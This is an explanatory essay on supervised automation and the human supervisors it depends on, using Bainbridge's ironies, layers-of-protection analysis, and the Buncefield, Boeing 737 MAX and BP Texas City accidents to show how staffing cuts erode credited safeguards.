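# Automated systems that depend on human supervisors, and what happens when the supervisors are cut

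## What supervised automation asks of people

Supervised automation does routine work by itself and relies on a person for whatever it cannot handle. Chemical plants, airliners on autopilot and driverless taxis all work this way. So do many AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps, often with little human input. A supervisor is anyone who must watch such a system and step in when it fails or asks for help. Most writers on industrial plants call this person the "operator". The supervisor may have very little to do when the system is running steadily, and is needed mainly in abnormal conditions, such as start-up, shutdown, a fault or an emergency.

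A petrol tank filling from a pipeline is a simple example. A gauge measures the level and sends it to a screen in a control room. When the level passes a set height, an alarm sounds, and the supervisor stops the flow or diverts it to another tank. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives the International Society of Automation's definition of an alarm as an audible or visible sign of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The alarm provides no protection by itself. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists what an alarm-based safeguard has to include: sensors, a device that announces the alarm, the operator's response, and the output equipment, such as a valve, that the operator works. If the plant's safety analysis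 counts the operator's action as a safeguard, that action is called a credited response.

The response chain runs from fault to remedy in six steps: detect, deliver the alarm, notice, diagnose, decide and act. Published schemes use fewer steps. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), an international standard, has detect, diagnose and respond, while Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, from a British offshore industry body, has detection, diagnosis, planning and action. The finer division is useful for staffing because it separates delivering an alarm from noticing it, and an alarm can sound in an empty room.

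On 11 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, overflowed and the petrol vapour exploded. HSE and the Environment Agency, acting jointly as the Competent Authority for major hazards, reconstructed the night in *Buncefield*. Filling had begun at 18:50 the evening before. At 03:05 the gauge reading froze while the level kept rising. A separate high-level switch, meant to sound a last alarm and close the valves automatically, also failed, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol spilled from 05:37. Passers-by and waiting tanker drivers saw the vapour cloud and told the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, and the cloud exploded almost at once. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

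| Step | What it takes at a filling tank | How things stood at Tank 912 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | A sensor registers that the level is too high | The gauge had frozen and the backup switch was inoperable |
| Deliver the alarm | The signal reaches a place where a supervisor is | All three level alarms depended on the frozen gauge, so there was nothing to deliver |
| Notice | The supervisor hears or sees the alarm and attends to it | One screen served many tanks, and this tank's window was at or near the back of a stack |
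| Diagnose | The supervisor works out which tank, which pipeline, and whether the alarm is genuine | Supervisors seem to have been unsure which pipeline was filling which tank |
| Decide | The supervisor chooses to stop, slow or divert the flow | Written procedures gave no guidance on filling past the high-level alarms |
| Act | The supervisor closes a valve, or gets someone else to | The on-screen emergency stop did nothing; halting this pipeline by hand meant phoning another terminal or using a call point on the neighbouring site |

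The problem in the first row was enough to cause the overflow. The lower rows list weaknesses that weren't tested that night. If the gauge had worked, the supervisors would have faced all of them.

The chain also has to finish in time. The time available runs from the first sign of a fault to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. At Tank 912 it was about two and a half hours, less the few minutes that valves take to close, and the supervisors did not know that it had started. More often the available time starts with the alarm. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, HSE asks plants to set alarm levels so that people can complete a defined response before matters escalate. For a tank, the time left after the alarm is the empty space above the alarm level divided by the rate of filling. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550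 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. An alarm level that left fifteen minutes at the old rate would leave just over nine at the new one.

Fifteen minutes is a realistic figure. Emerson's *The Complete Guide to API 2350, 5th Ed*, an instrument maker's guide to the American Petroleum Institute's standard on overfilling, lists the default times a site must allow between the high-level alarm and an overflow (or an automatic cut-off, if the tank has one). They range from 60 minutes for tanks with no automatic gauge to 15 for tanks with an independent alarm. A site may use a shorter time only after validating how long its own people take to respond, which depends on how many are on duty, where they are, what else they must do, and who can help them.

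### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what supervised automation demands of people. It deals mainly with process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She began with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate them. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers who automate everything they can also still leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are not chosen to suit people's strengths, and they often come with little support. People must monitor the automatic system and either take over from it when necessary or call someone who can.

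Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output oscillates around the target. This skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Such an operator has to wait for feedback after each action and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Bainbridge argues that because operators take over when something is already wrong and unusual actions are necessary, they should be more skilled and less busy than average. Supervised automation tends to leave them less skilled and busier.

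She distinguished two sorts of knowledge that diagnosis requires. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People gain it by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it well only if they retrieve it often. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later recruits would not have those skills. The second sort is a running picture of what the process is doing now, including the predictions and decisions already made and the actions likely to come next. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. A supervisor summoned by an alarm does not have that time, and anyone who must act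 quickly will act on minimal information. If a tank will overflow fifteen minutes after the alarm, building the picture could take all of those fifteen minutes.

The remaining task is monitoring, but people cannot keep watching effectively for long when almost nothing happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarm systems, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working properly. The supervisor is unlikely to notice, having learned over a long quiet period to trust the automatic systems. Making people log the readings does not help much, since they can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, with "alarms on alarms" where necessary.

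Buncefield is close to a worked example of this problem. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising the gauge and letting it settle, but only sometimes logged the fault. People did notice the fault when they looked. On the night of the explosion, they were relying on the alarms, as was the practice there, and no alarm normally meant that a tank was fine. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the measured level and the filling data disagreed, which is very nearly the remedy Bainbridge had in mind 22 years before the explosion.

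If a plant installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis even for that. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and the difficulty has grown since she wrote.

She proposed modest remedies. She would automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and elsewhere give people some hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't prepare them for a fault that nobody has thought of. Written procedures can't cover everything either, and it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence. Frequent alarms at least give a supervisor practice, and her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs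 human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper combines a few dozen published findings into an argument and adds one anecdote, about a plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. It reports no experiment of its own, and the loss of skill in later generations was a worry rather than a result. The argument does not depend on that loss, because supervisors who seldom handle a plant, lack a current picture of it and have little time will have trouble however they were trained.

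In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate Bainbridge's ironies and accuse their own field of treating people as components whose variation is a flaw. They argue that variation keeps systems running, because work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it. The Buncefield supervisors had put a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind themselves that tanks were nearly full, though no designer had asked for one. They also let levels run past the high alarm, and occasionally past the one above it, so their improvising had risks as well as benefits. This objection is useful for staffing because a list of official duties will miss some of what people contribute, and a manager who cuts from the list will not notice that those contributions are lost.

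### Four ways supervision shrinks

The simplest way to cut supervision is to put fewer people on duty. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, developed an assessment method for HSE after its inspectors saw chemical sites reducing their operating teams. A smaller team may be unable to carry out some manoeuvres. They mention anecdotal evidence of teams that once recovered a plant after a trip (an automatic stoppage) and now have to accept a shutdown. The smaller team may still be quite safe if the plant can shut down safely. A crew of one is more exposed, because when the supervisor goes out to look at a pump, nobody stays behind to notice other problems, diagnose them and decide what to do.

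Supervision also thins when the same people receive more systems to watch, or one system that is busier. Nobody need lose a job. Throughput at the Buncefield site had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and a good part of the increase came in 2002, when a neighbouring terminal closed and its fuel came across. By 2005 the supervisors were on 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. Management tried to add a supervisor, but a resignation cancelled out the new recruit. The existing staff resisted an extra post as well, because it would cost them overtime pay. The quantity to watch here is utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time that arriving work takes up. When it is high, a new alarm waits behind whatever the supervisor is already doing. (Buncefield is not a clean case of cost-cutting: the sentencing judge noted that the prosecution had not made it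 a major feature, and put the failings down more to slackness and complacency.)

Moving people off site doesn't reduce their number, but it changes what they can perceive and reach. HSE warns that when companies centralise control, communication often suffers and operators can lose their hands-on overview of the real plant. HSE's *Human factors* cites a 2002 study in which many of the sites surveyed had already increased their remote operation or planned to. At Buncefield, the people who finally detected the overflow were standing near it, and most of them did not work there. For vehicles and mobile machines, help from a person at a distance is called remote assistance.

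Some automated systems also run for hours with nobody present. The American tank standard, as Emerson sets it out, distinguishes sites where staff stay for the whole delivery, sites where they attend only the beginning and end (at least the first and last 30 minutes), and sites where no one attends. Tank 912's gauge froze more than eight hours into filling, well after the first half-hour. The standard allows unattended filling only where the tank has an independent alarm and a person or computer monitors the whole delivery from elsewhere. When nobody is present, the provisions that matter most are escalation, which passes an unanswered alarm to another person after a set time, and the fallback, which is what the system does by itself when no supervisor responds.

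All four changes can leave normal running unaffected, because the automation does the work then. Output holds up, costs fall, and the missing capacity has no effect until a fault requires it. Suppose faults that need a person occur at random, once every five years on average. A crew that could not handle any of them would still have about an 82% chance of getting through its first year without one. This is why the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) covers whether staffing levels are adequate for abnormal and emergency situations as well as normal ones. Companies have a formal procedure, called management of change, for reviewing the risks of altering equipment, procedures or staffing before they do so. HSE has found that they often apply it less thoroughly to changes in the organisation than to changes in the plant.

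Even an accident may not reveal the change. Brabazon and Conlin found that investigators rarely named staffing as a cause, though they often described missed alarms, late responses and heavy workloads during upsets. They suggested this was partly because investigators took the number of people on duty as given and looked for the fault in whatever had failed to make up for it.

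## How a person's response is counted as a safeguard

Many companies use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a hazardous plant has enough safeguards. Several chemical companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, and a textbook followed in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write that analysts have probably carried out several million analyses since then. Bridges and Dowell were also the textbook's principal authors. The method takes one cause and one consequence at a time and aims to estimate the risk to about the nearest power of ten.

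The analyst starts with the initiating event, the fault that sets things off, and estimates how many times a year it happens. Next comes a list of safeguards, each able to stop the accident without help from the others. Each has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when the fault arrives. If the safeguards are independent of one another, the rest is multiplication:

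accidents per year = faults per year × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

The analyst may include factors for circumstances, such as the share of the year when a tank is filling, and then compares the result with a target.

Suppose a fault occurs once a decade. A supervisor who should respond to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. An accident happens only if both fail, so the calculated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year. Then suppose the company leaves the supervisor's post empty half the time. The response always fails when the post is empty and fails 1 time in 10 when it is staffed, so overall it fails 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of the time.

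| The supervisor's post | Chance that the response fails | Accidents per year | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always filled | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Empty one hour in ten | 0.19 | 0.00019 | About 5,300 years |
| Empty half the time | 0.55 | 0.00055 | About 1,800 years |
| Always empty | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The equipment is the same in every row. Leaving the post empty for one hour in ten nearly doubles the accident rate, even if faults are no more likely in that hour than in any other. With nobody there, the owner would need a shutdown system that fails only 1 time in 1,000 to bring the accident rate back to 0.0001. One person's response may also be counted in the analyses of many faults, in which case an empty post raises the risk from all of them.

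After Buncefield, industry and regulators set up the Process Safety Leadership Group, which published its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, in 2009. The report's table of tolerable risk for a single accident scenario has an upper limit of 0.0001 a year, even for one death. If the accident in the example would kill someone, the fully staffed plant is at that limit and the other three exceed it.

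### What earns the credit

The Process Safety Leadership Group requires every safeguard to be effective, independent and auditable. For an alarm, "effective" covers the whole arrangement from sensor to valve, including a person who knows what to do and can do it in time. No part of that arrangement may be the component that has already failed, so Tank 912's alarms, which all relied on the gauge, would have received no credit when the gauge stuck. Three further conditions are that the response is in the written instructions, that people practise it, and that "an operator is always present and available to respond to the alarm". A post that is empty half the time receives no credit under that last condition, so a strict analyst would enter 0.001 for it instead of 0.00055.

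In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) explains how the regulator interprets a claim that a supervisor is "available". Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, helped to write the Leadership Group's guidance and to assess the analyses that fuel depots submitted after Buncefield. He says HSE would refuse the credit if the supervisor has other demands on their time. A company can therefore lose credit for a response by giving the supervisor other duties, even if it removes no one.

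A person's response is usually credited with reducing risk by no more than a factor of ten, meaning a failure probability no lower than 0.1. HSE sets the same limit for ordinary alarms. The limit applies to the whole arrangement, so an excellent sensor does not increase the credit. Claiming more requires meeting the much stricter standard for safety shutdown systems and having a specialist assess the human part.

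The 0.1 figure is a convention with some evidence behind it. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports drills at three chemical companies, in which a tester handed a randomly chosen worker a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The companies ran 98 drills across 12 alarms, and nobody failed. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Some alarms were drilled only five times, which is weak evidence for any one alarm because someone who failed one time in ten would still pass five drills in a row 59% of the time. Together, the 98 passes are good evidence that trained people fail less than one time in ten once they know about an alarm. But because the card told workers about the alarm, the drills tested only the second half of the response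 chain, from diagnosis onwards.

For sites without drill results, Bridges and colleagues calculate the probability of failure by multiplying a lowest error rate of 0.0008 by a practice factor, roughly (250/n)^0.6 for a person who meets or rehearses the alarm n times a year. At once a year, the factor is about 27 and the probability is 0.022. Further multipliers describe conditions at the site. When the time available is barely adequate, about two-thirds of what one would expect to have, the multiplier is 10. This raises the probability to 0.22, which is over the limit, so the response no longer earns credit. Working more than 80 hours a week carries a multiplier of 20, and Buncefield's supervisors sometimes worked 84. The multipliers adapt a method from the nuclear industry using the consultants' own data, so the exact values deserve little weight, but they show how easily a site could lose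 the credit by cutting its crew.

Few sites would find out if staffing cuts made the 0.1 value invalid, so it can stay in the file long after the cuts. Bridges and colleagues write that analysts often pick values from published lists without validating them for the site. Most companies that Bridges's group deals with accept that instruments need regular testing, but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

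### Why one person is one safeguard

Counting one supervisor as two safeguards can understate the risk. A tank might have a high-level alarm and a second alarm above it, with the same person responding to both. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives a joint failure probability of 0.01, the same as the automatic shutdown in the example, but this assumes that the person's two responses fail independently.

Multiplying the chances of missing each alarm is wrong because whatever made the person miss the first alarm is probably still present at the second. They may be ill, exhausted, busy elsewhere or mistaken about which tank is filling. Suppose the supervisor is unable to respond 5% of the time, and other lapses bring the total chance of missing a single alarm to 10%. The chance of missing both is then about 5.3%, five times the 1% that multiplication gives. Almost all of that risk comes from the times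 when the supervisor could not have answered any alarm.

The simplest form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) does not count a person's response to a fault as a safeguard if that person caused the fault. Bridges and colleagues go further, allowing an analyst to count a work group, such as one operating shift, only once in a scenario. People in the same group share a handover and instructions, and often the same wrong idea. The Process Safety Leadership Group is also wary of having one worker check another. The checker may assume that an experienced colleague got it right, and the colleague may take less care knowing that a check will follow.

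Merging two jobs can remove a safeguard. If one person routes the fuel and a sufficiently independent person watches the tank, an analyst may be able to count the second person's response to a routing error as a safeguard. When one person does both jobs, the analyst can no longer count that response, and the calculated risk goes up tenfold.

### Whether there is time

A credited response also has to fit within the time available. Each step of the response chain takes some of it:

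detect + deliver the alarm + notice + diagnose + decide + act ≤ time available

Bridges and colleagues group the steps into detection, decision and response. They allow five minutes for the decision when the signal is clear and the process simple, and ten when the supervisor must work out the cause. Both times assume written troubleshooting guidance and continuous staffing in the control room or near the alarm. If the plant relies on someone walking round every four hours, detection alone can take four hours. LOPA gives no credit for diagnosing a fault that nobody has seen before.

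A hypothetical tank will overflow 15 minutes after its alarm sounds unless someone closes a valve. The supervisor notices the alarm within a minute, spends five minutes deciding, and radios a colleague outside, who takes six minutes to reach the valve and close it. The whole response takes 12 minutes. If the company removes the outside post, the supervisor has to walk from the control room, and closing the valve takes 12 minutes instead of six. The response now takes 18 minutes, so the tank overflows before even a competent supervisor can reach the valve. The original crew would also have failed if the flow had risen as it did at Buncefield, leaving just over nine minutes.

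A worked example in the Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance uses response time to set the height of a tank's last alarm. The level rises 2.43 metres an hour, and the company allows ten minutes for the response, based on timings from its own emergency exercises. The alarm must therefore be 0.4 metres below the overfill level. If the crew needed 20 minutes, the gap would have to be 0.8 metres, so the company would have to lower the alarm and give up some storage. The group also advises analysts to consider the least experienced person who might be on duty, and experienced people who have never encountered this particular alarm.

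### The pilots' three seconds

An assumption about how people will respond can be wrong even when everyone needed is present. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS before the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

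Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a failure within three or four seconds, according to press accounts and official reports. ThePrint breaks this down as one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. American certification ranks failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The expected quick reaction was one reason for the milder rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that this rating did not require duplicate sensors. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

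*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes how Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. Boeing moved the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS controlled) and watched how the pilots responded. The tests left out the other warnings that the faulty sensor triggered on the real flights, including a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on those flights had to work out which of several procedures came first, and most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

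The crew that crashed in Indonesia and the crew that flew the same aircraft the evening before each took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The earlier crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to identify the trouble and stop MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that, before these flights, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reported.

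The earlier crew was just as slow at first and landed safely, so the extra seconds did not make the crashes inevitable. The greater harm came from the software that the assumption allowed, which could act repeatedly on one bad sensor and leave the pilots to correct it. The chemical companies' drills have a similar gap, because a card describes one alarm and a real fault might set off others too.

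### Work that nobody counts

LOPA also leaves out useful work. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of field staff who occasionally look at tank levels. Their checks may well reduce the risk, but they get no credit because no procedure requires them, and they can become less frequent without anyone reviewing the change. Hollnagel and Dekker stress the difference between work as designed and work as done, and these checks, like the alarm clock in the Buncefield control room, are part of work as done.

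Some of this work matters only in a disaster. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes two cases from nuclear power. In one, on 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden sent a surge through the plant's electrical systems. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but the surge had disabled several backup power units, and two of the four emergency diesel generators could not start by themselves. The control room lost sensor readings, so the staff could not tell whether the control rods had gone in. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand, got their instruments back and confirmed the position of the rods. An investigation concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power supplies had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours.

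On the evening of 19 October 1989, a turbine failed at the Vandellós 1 nuclear plant in Spain, and leaking hydrogen exploded. The reactor stopped automatically. The fire melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to most of the valves and burned through electrical cables. Seawater from the turbine cooling system flooded the reactor building through a door that someone had left open. The internal communication system and the lights around the turbines failed. Pressure in the cooling circuit came within 0.4 bar of the point where the reactor could have lost much of its coolant, and the temperature came within 5 °C of a total loss of cooling. The staff concentrated on keeping the two remaining main circulation fans running. Every air-driven valve also had a handwheel, so they went to the valves and turned them by hand, and by the next day they had restored the system that removed the reactor's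 heat.

The handwheels were part of the design, but no LOPA could have credited the people who improvised with them, because the method excludes diagnosis of a novel fault. Leaving such work out makes the calculated risk higher than the true risk, which is cautious when judging whether a plant is safe enough. That caution is lost when managers use the same analysis to choose which posts to cut, because someone whose only credited task is closing one valve will look easy to replace with a motor.

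Nobody knows how often such rescues happen. Lackman and Söderlund point out that when someone stops an incident early there is usually no report, so the records over-represent human error. They chose their two cases because people had made a large difference. They do not say how many people it took, so the cases cannot show how small a crew could have coped. They also explain why nuclear designers distrust hurried intervention. Under international guidance, automatic safety systems should handle foreseen events for about 30 minutes without help, so that staff have time to understand what is happening before they act.

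## How staff are cut while the system stays the same

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overflowed during a start-up, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring another 180. One board operator was at the controls, starting up the tower while also running two other process units. The operator reported to a shift manager, whom BP called a frontline supervisor. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final investigation report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, traces the decisions that left one person at the controls back to a cost comparison in 1994.

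### From a benchmark to one post

Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP at the end of 1998. In 1994 it compared its staffing with the Solomon indices, which rank refineries against one another. Cutting headcount by 18% at Texas City and a second refinery in Whiting, Indiana, would bring them to the average for the leanest quarter of refineries and save $22 million to $33 million. A 31% cut would bring them level with the best performers and save $42 million to $61 million. According to a study that Amoco commissioned from the consultants McKinsey, crews would be large enough for normal running, with "no additional personnel on hand to guard against 'peaks'" such as absences and emergency shutdowns.

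A headcount index measures how many people a refinery employs, but not how many it needs when something goes wrong or whether its equipment is reliable enough for a small crew. From 1992 to 2002, Texas City stayed in the lowest group on Solomon's benchmark for how much of the time a plant is fit to run. A large part of the danger also comes during start-ups, which take up a small part of the year. Amoco's analysis of 15 years of operations, finished in 1996, found that incidents were ten times as likely during a start-up as in normal running. When the company assessed the minimum crew for each unit that year, staff worried that they would be unable to manage upsets of the kind they had already seen, but the assessment did not pursue the concern.

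In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company to cut its cash costs for 2001 to at least 25% below those of 1998. The head of refining told his managers to treat this as a directive. One refinery's manager thought this was unsafe after years of cuts in the 1990s, and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery came close to the target, reducing its fixed costs by about 23% in a year. According to its strategy document, part of the saving would come from "roughly 15% fewer employees". The refinery's isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for petrol, shared a control room with another unit. Each unit had its own board operator until the refinery merged the two posts into one.

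Managers reviewed the merged post for safety in 1999. The review recommended an extra, dedicated board operator for "critical transitions" during start-ups and shutdowns, but didn't define the phrase. A 2001 review of a proposal to give the same operator a third unit recommended two board operators at any planned start-up or shutdown. The operator took on the third unit in 2003, according to a press release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). The written procedure, however, required a second operator only for certain steps, such as feeding one set of reactors or starting two units at once. It did not require one for starting the tower that later overflowed.

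The refinery reviewed the job that the cut produced, but nobody formally reviewed how the 25% target would affect safety. By the time the job was reviewed, the reviewers could only ask for some of the lost cover to be restored. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) states that the refinery carried out no management-of-change reviews for staff reductions, but the Board's own investigators had described two. In 2007, the Board asked the federal workplace-safety regulator to require such reviews for staffing changes and budget cuts. By March 2025, this was the only one of the Board's 26 recommendations from the accident still open.

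BP's assessors also watched the merged job and timed each task. With all three units running steadily, the tasks filled about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift (87.5%). The Board cites research in which upsets more than doubled an operator's workload. If the three units shared the 10.5 hours equally, doubling the work on just one would add 3.5 hours and bring the total to 14, two hours longer than the shift.

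Staff kept objecting. In November 2000 their union complained in writing that units were running with fewer operators than an emergency shutdown required. Four years later a shift manager for the three units emailed his superiors that they needed two board operators to run safely, particularly during upsets. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed the workforce reported that people there saw understaffing as a major cause of accidents. Yet the figures that executives followed most closely looked good. In July 2004 the site reported its best-ever injury rate. That rate mostly counted falls and similar mishaps, so it was a poor measure of whether a crew could handle an upset.

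Also in 2004, the refinery's managers planned to rely on people and procedures for safety, rather than new hardware, wherever possible. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for error". The refinery was therefore relying more on its operators for safety after years of reducing their number.

### The morning of the start-up

The tower, which separated light liquids from heavy ones, was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. During the night, another operator had begun filling it from a small control room beside the unit. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. A second alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed the failure. Operators normally filled the tower past the alarms because they feared that a low level would interrupt the flow to a furnace and halt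 the start-up. The night operator left early, and the main logbook had one line about his work.

The board operator took over shortly after 6 a.m., in a control room about 500 feet from the unit. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He took the log entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. He also believed he had orders not to send the heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the valve that drained the tower. Feed began to flow at 9:51, and for the next three hours almost nothing came out.

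| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge's calibration came from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975. Its error was hard to spot because the reading was plausible. The board operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and the second alarm stayed silent, which seemed to confirm that it had. Nobody outside could check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

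The flow readings were enough to reveal the mistake. Feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, or 2,500 barrels in three hours, and BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) gives the tower's volume as about 3,700 barrels. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing roughly 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a closed valve. Even if that reading had been correct, nearly 2,000 barrels would have been unaccounted for after three hours. But the inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, the control system did not compare them, and BP's training had not taught operators to do so.

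Hardly anyone was in a position to question him. The shift manager who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and left at 10:47 for a family emergency. The other manager on duty had very little experience with the unit and was busy starting up a different one. Two technicians who could have helped at the board were also working on that other start-up. An outside operator with more than nine years' experience, most of it at the control board, was organising contractors, looking for a replacement part and training two recruits. BP's guidelines called for experienced people at every start-up, and a trainee, on his manager's instructions, had initialled the step on the start-up checklist confirming that staffing was adequate.

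At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew blamed overheating, as in earlier start-ups, and vented some gas and turned down the furnace. By now the board operator was worried that no heavy liquid was leaving the tower. After talking to the experienced outside operator, he began opening the drain valve, but liquid did not flow until 12:59. The hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger on its way out and warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower swelled and began to boil, and at 1:14 they spilled into the pipe at the top. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. As at Buncefield, time had been running out for hours without anyone knowing, and the crew now had about six minutes to diagnose the problem. Feed was still entering the tower when the resulting cloud exploded at 1:20.

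### What a second operator could have changed

BP's investigators and the Chemical Safety Board disagreed about whether the unit was short of people, because they were counting different things. BP reported in May 2005 that it had a "larger than normal operating contingent", while the Board called it understaffed for a start-up. Three outside operators normally covered all three units, and on the day of the explosion the isomerisation unit alone had five. But two of the five were trainees and another had seven months' experience there. The extra people were also outside, where they couldn't see the flow screens, and there was still only one person at the control board.

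A second board operator would have had time to compare those screens and ask where the liquid was going. The first operator asked himself that at about 12:40 and acted within minutes. If he had done so two hours earlier, the tower would probably not have overflowed. But a second operator would have had much the same training and habits, and most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedure. Both operators would also have been reading the same false gauge, so they would not have been independent safeguards.

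The evidence that the board operator was overloaded is also indirect. The Board concluded that neither the phone calls he handled nor a safety meeting in the control room was likely to have distracted him. The 10.5-hour figure is for an ordinary day, and there is no equivalent measurement for that morning.

Some other changes would have been more certain to help. The tower had no automatic cut-off triggered by a high level, which would have stopped the feed whatever the crew believed. An accurate gauge would at least have stayed at the top of its scale instead of drifting down. Repairing the second alarm might have helped less, because it would have sounded during the night and the crew was used to carrying on with the first one active. The number of deaths depended on other decisions. All 15 of the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the vent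 stack, and nobody had moved them out for the start-up.

The effects of wider staff cuts are harder to separate from other causes. Between 1998 and 2004 the refinery's central training staff fell from 28 to eight. The training coordinator for the three units spent only about 5% of his time on training, because he was filling in for other managers, drawing up schedules and helping with projects. The 1999 cost cuts also reduced maintenance, engineering, supervision and inspection staff. These losses would have weakened a crew of two as well as a crew of one, but they do not explain everything. Managers put off repairing the level gauge because they thought the maintenance schedule left too little time, and the Board did not attribute that to a shortage of technicians.

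The refinery probably lost a real chance to catch the error because the operator was missing, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

The Board similarly lists it among the root causes as one of several management failures. The Board recommended extra board operators for start-ups, along with better instruments and automatic controls.

### Why accident reports seldom name staffing

BP's first report contained little about the merged post. It concluded that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed the start-up procedure, and it criticised absent managers and a lack of applied skill. Oil & Gas Journal covered the report under the headline *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). A clerk using that report to classify the accident in a database would probably have chosen "operator error", while one using the Board's report could have added "staffing".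 BP said in 2007 that it disagreed with parts of the Board's findings but did not elaborate, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007).

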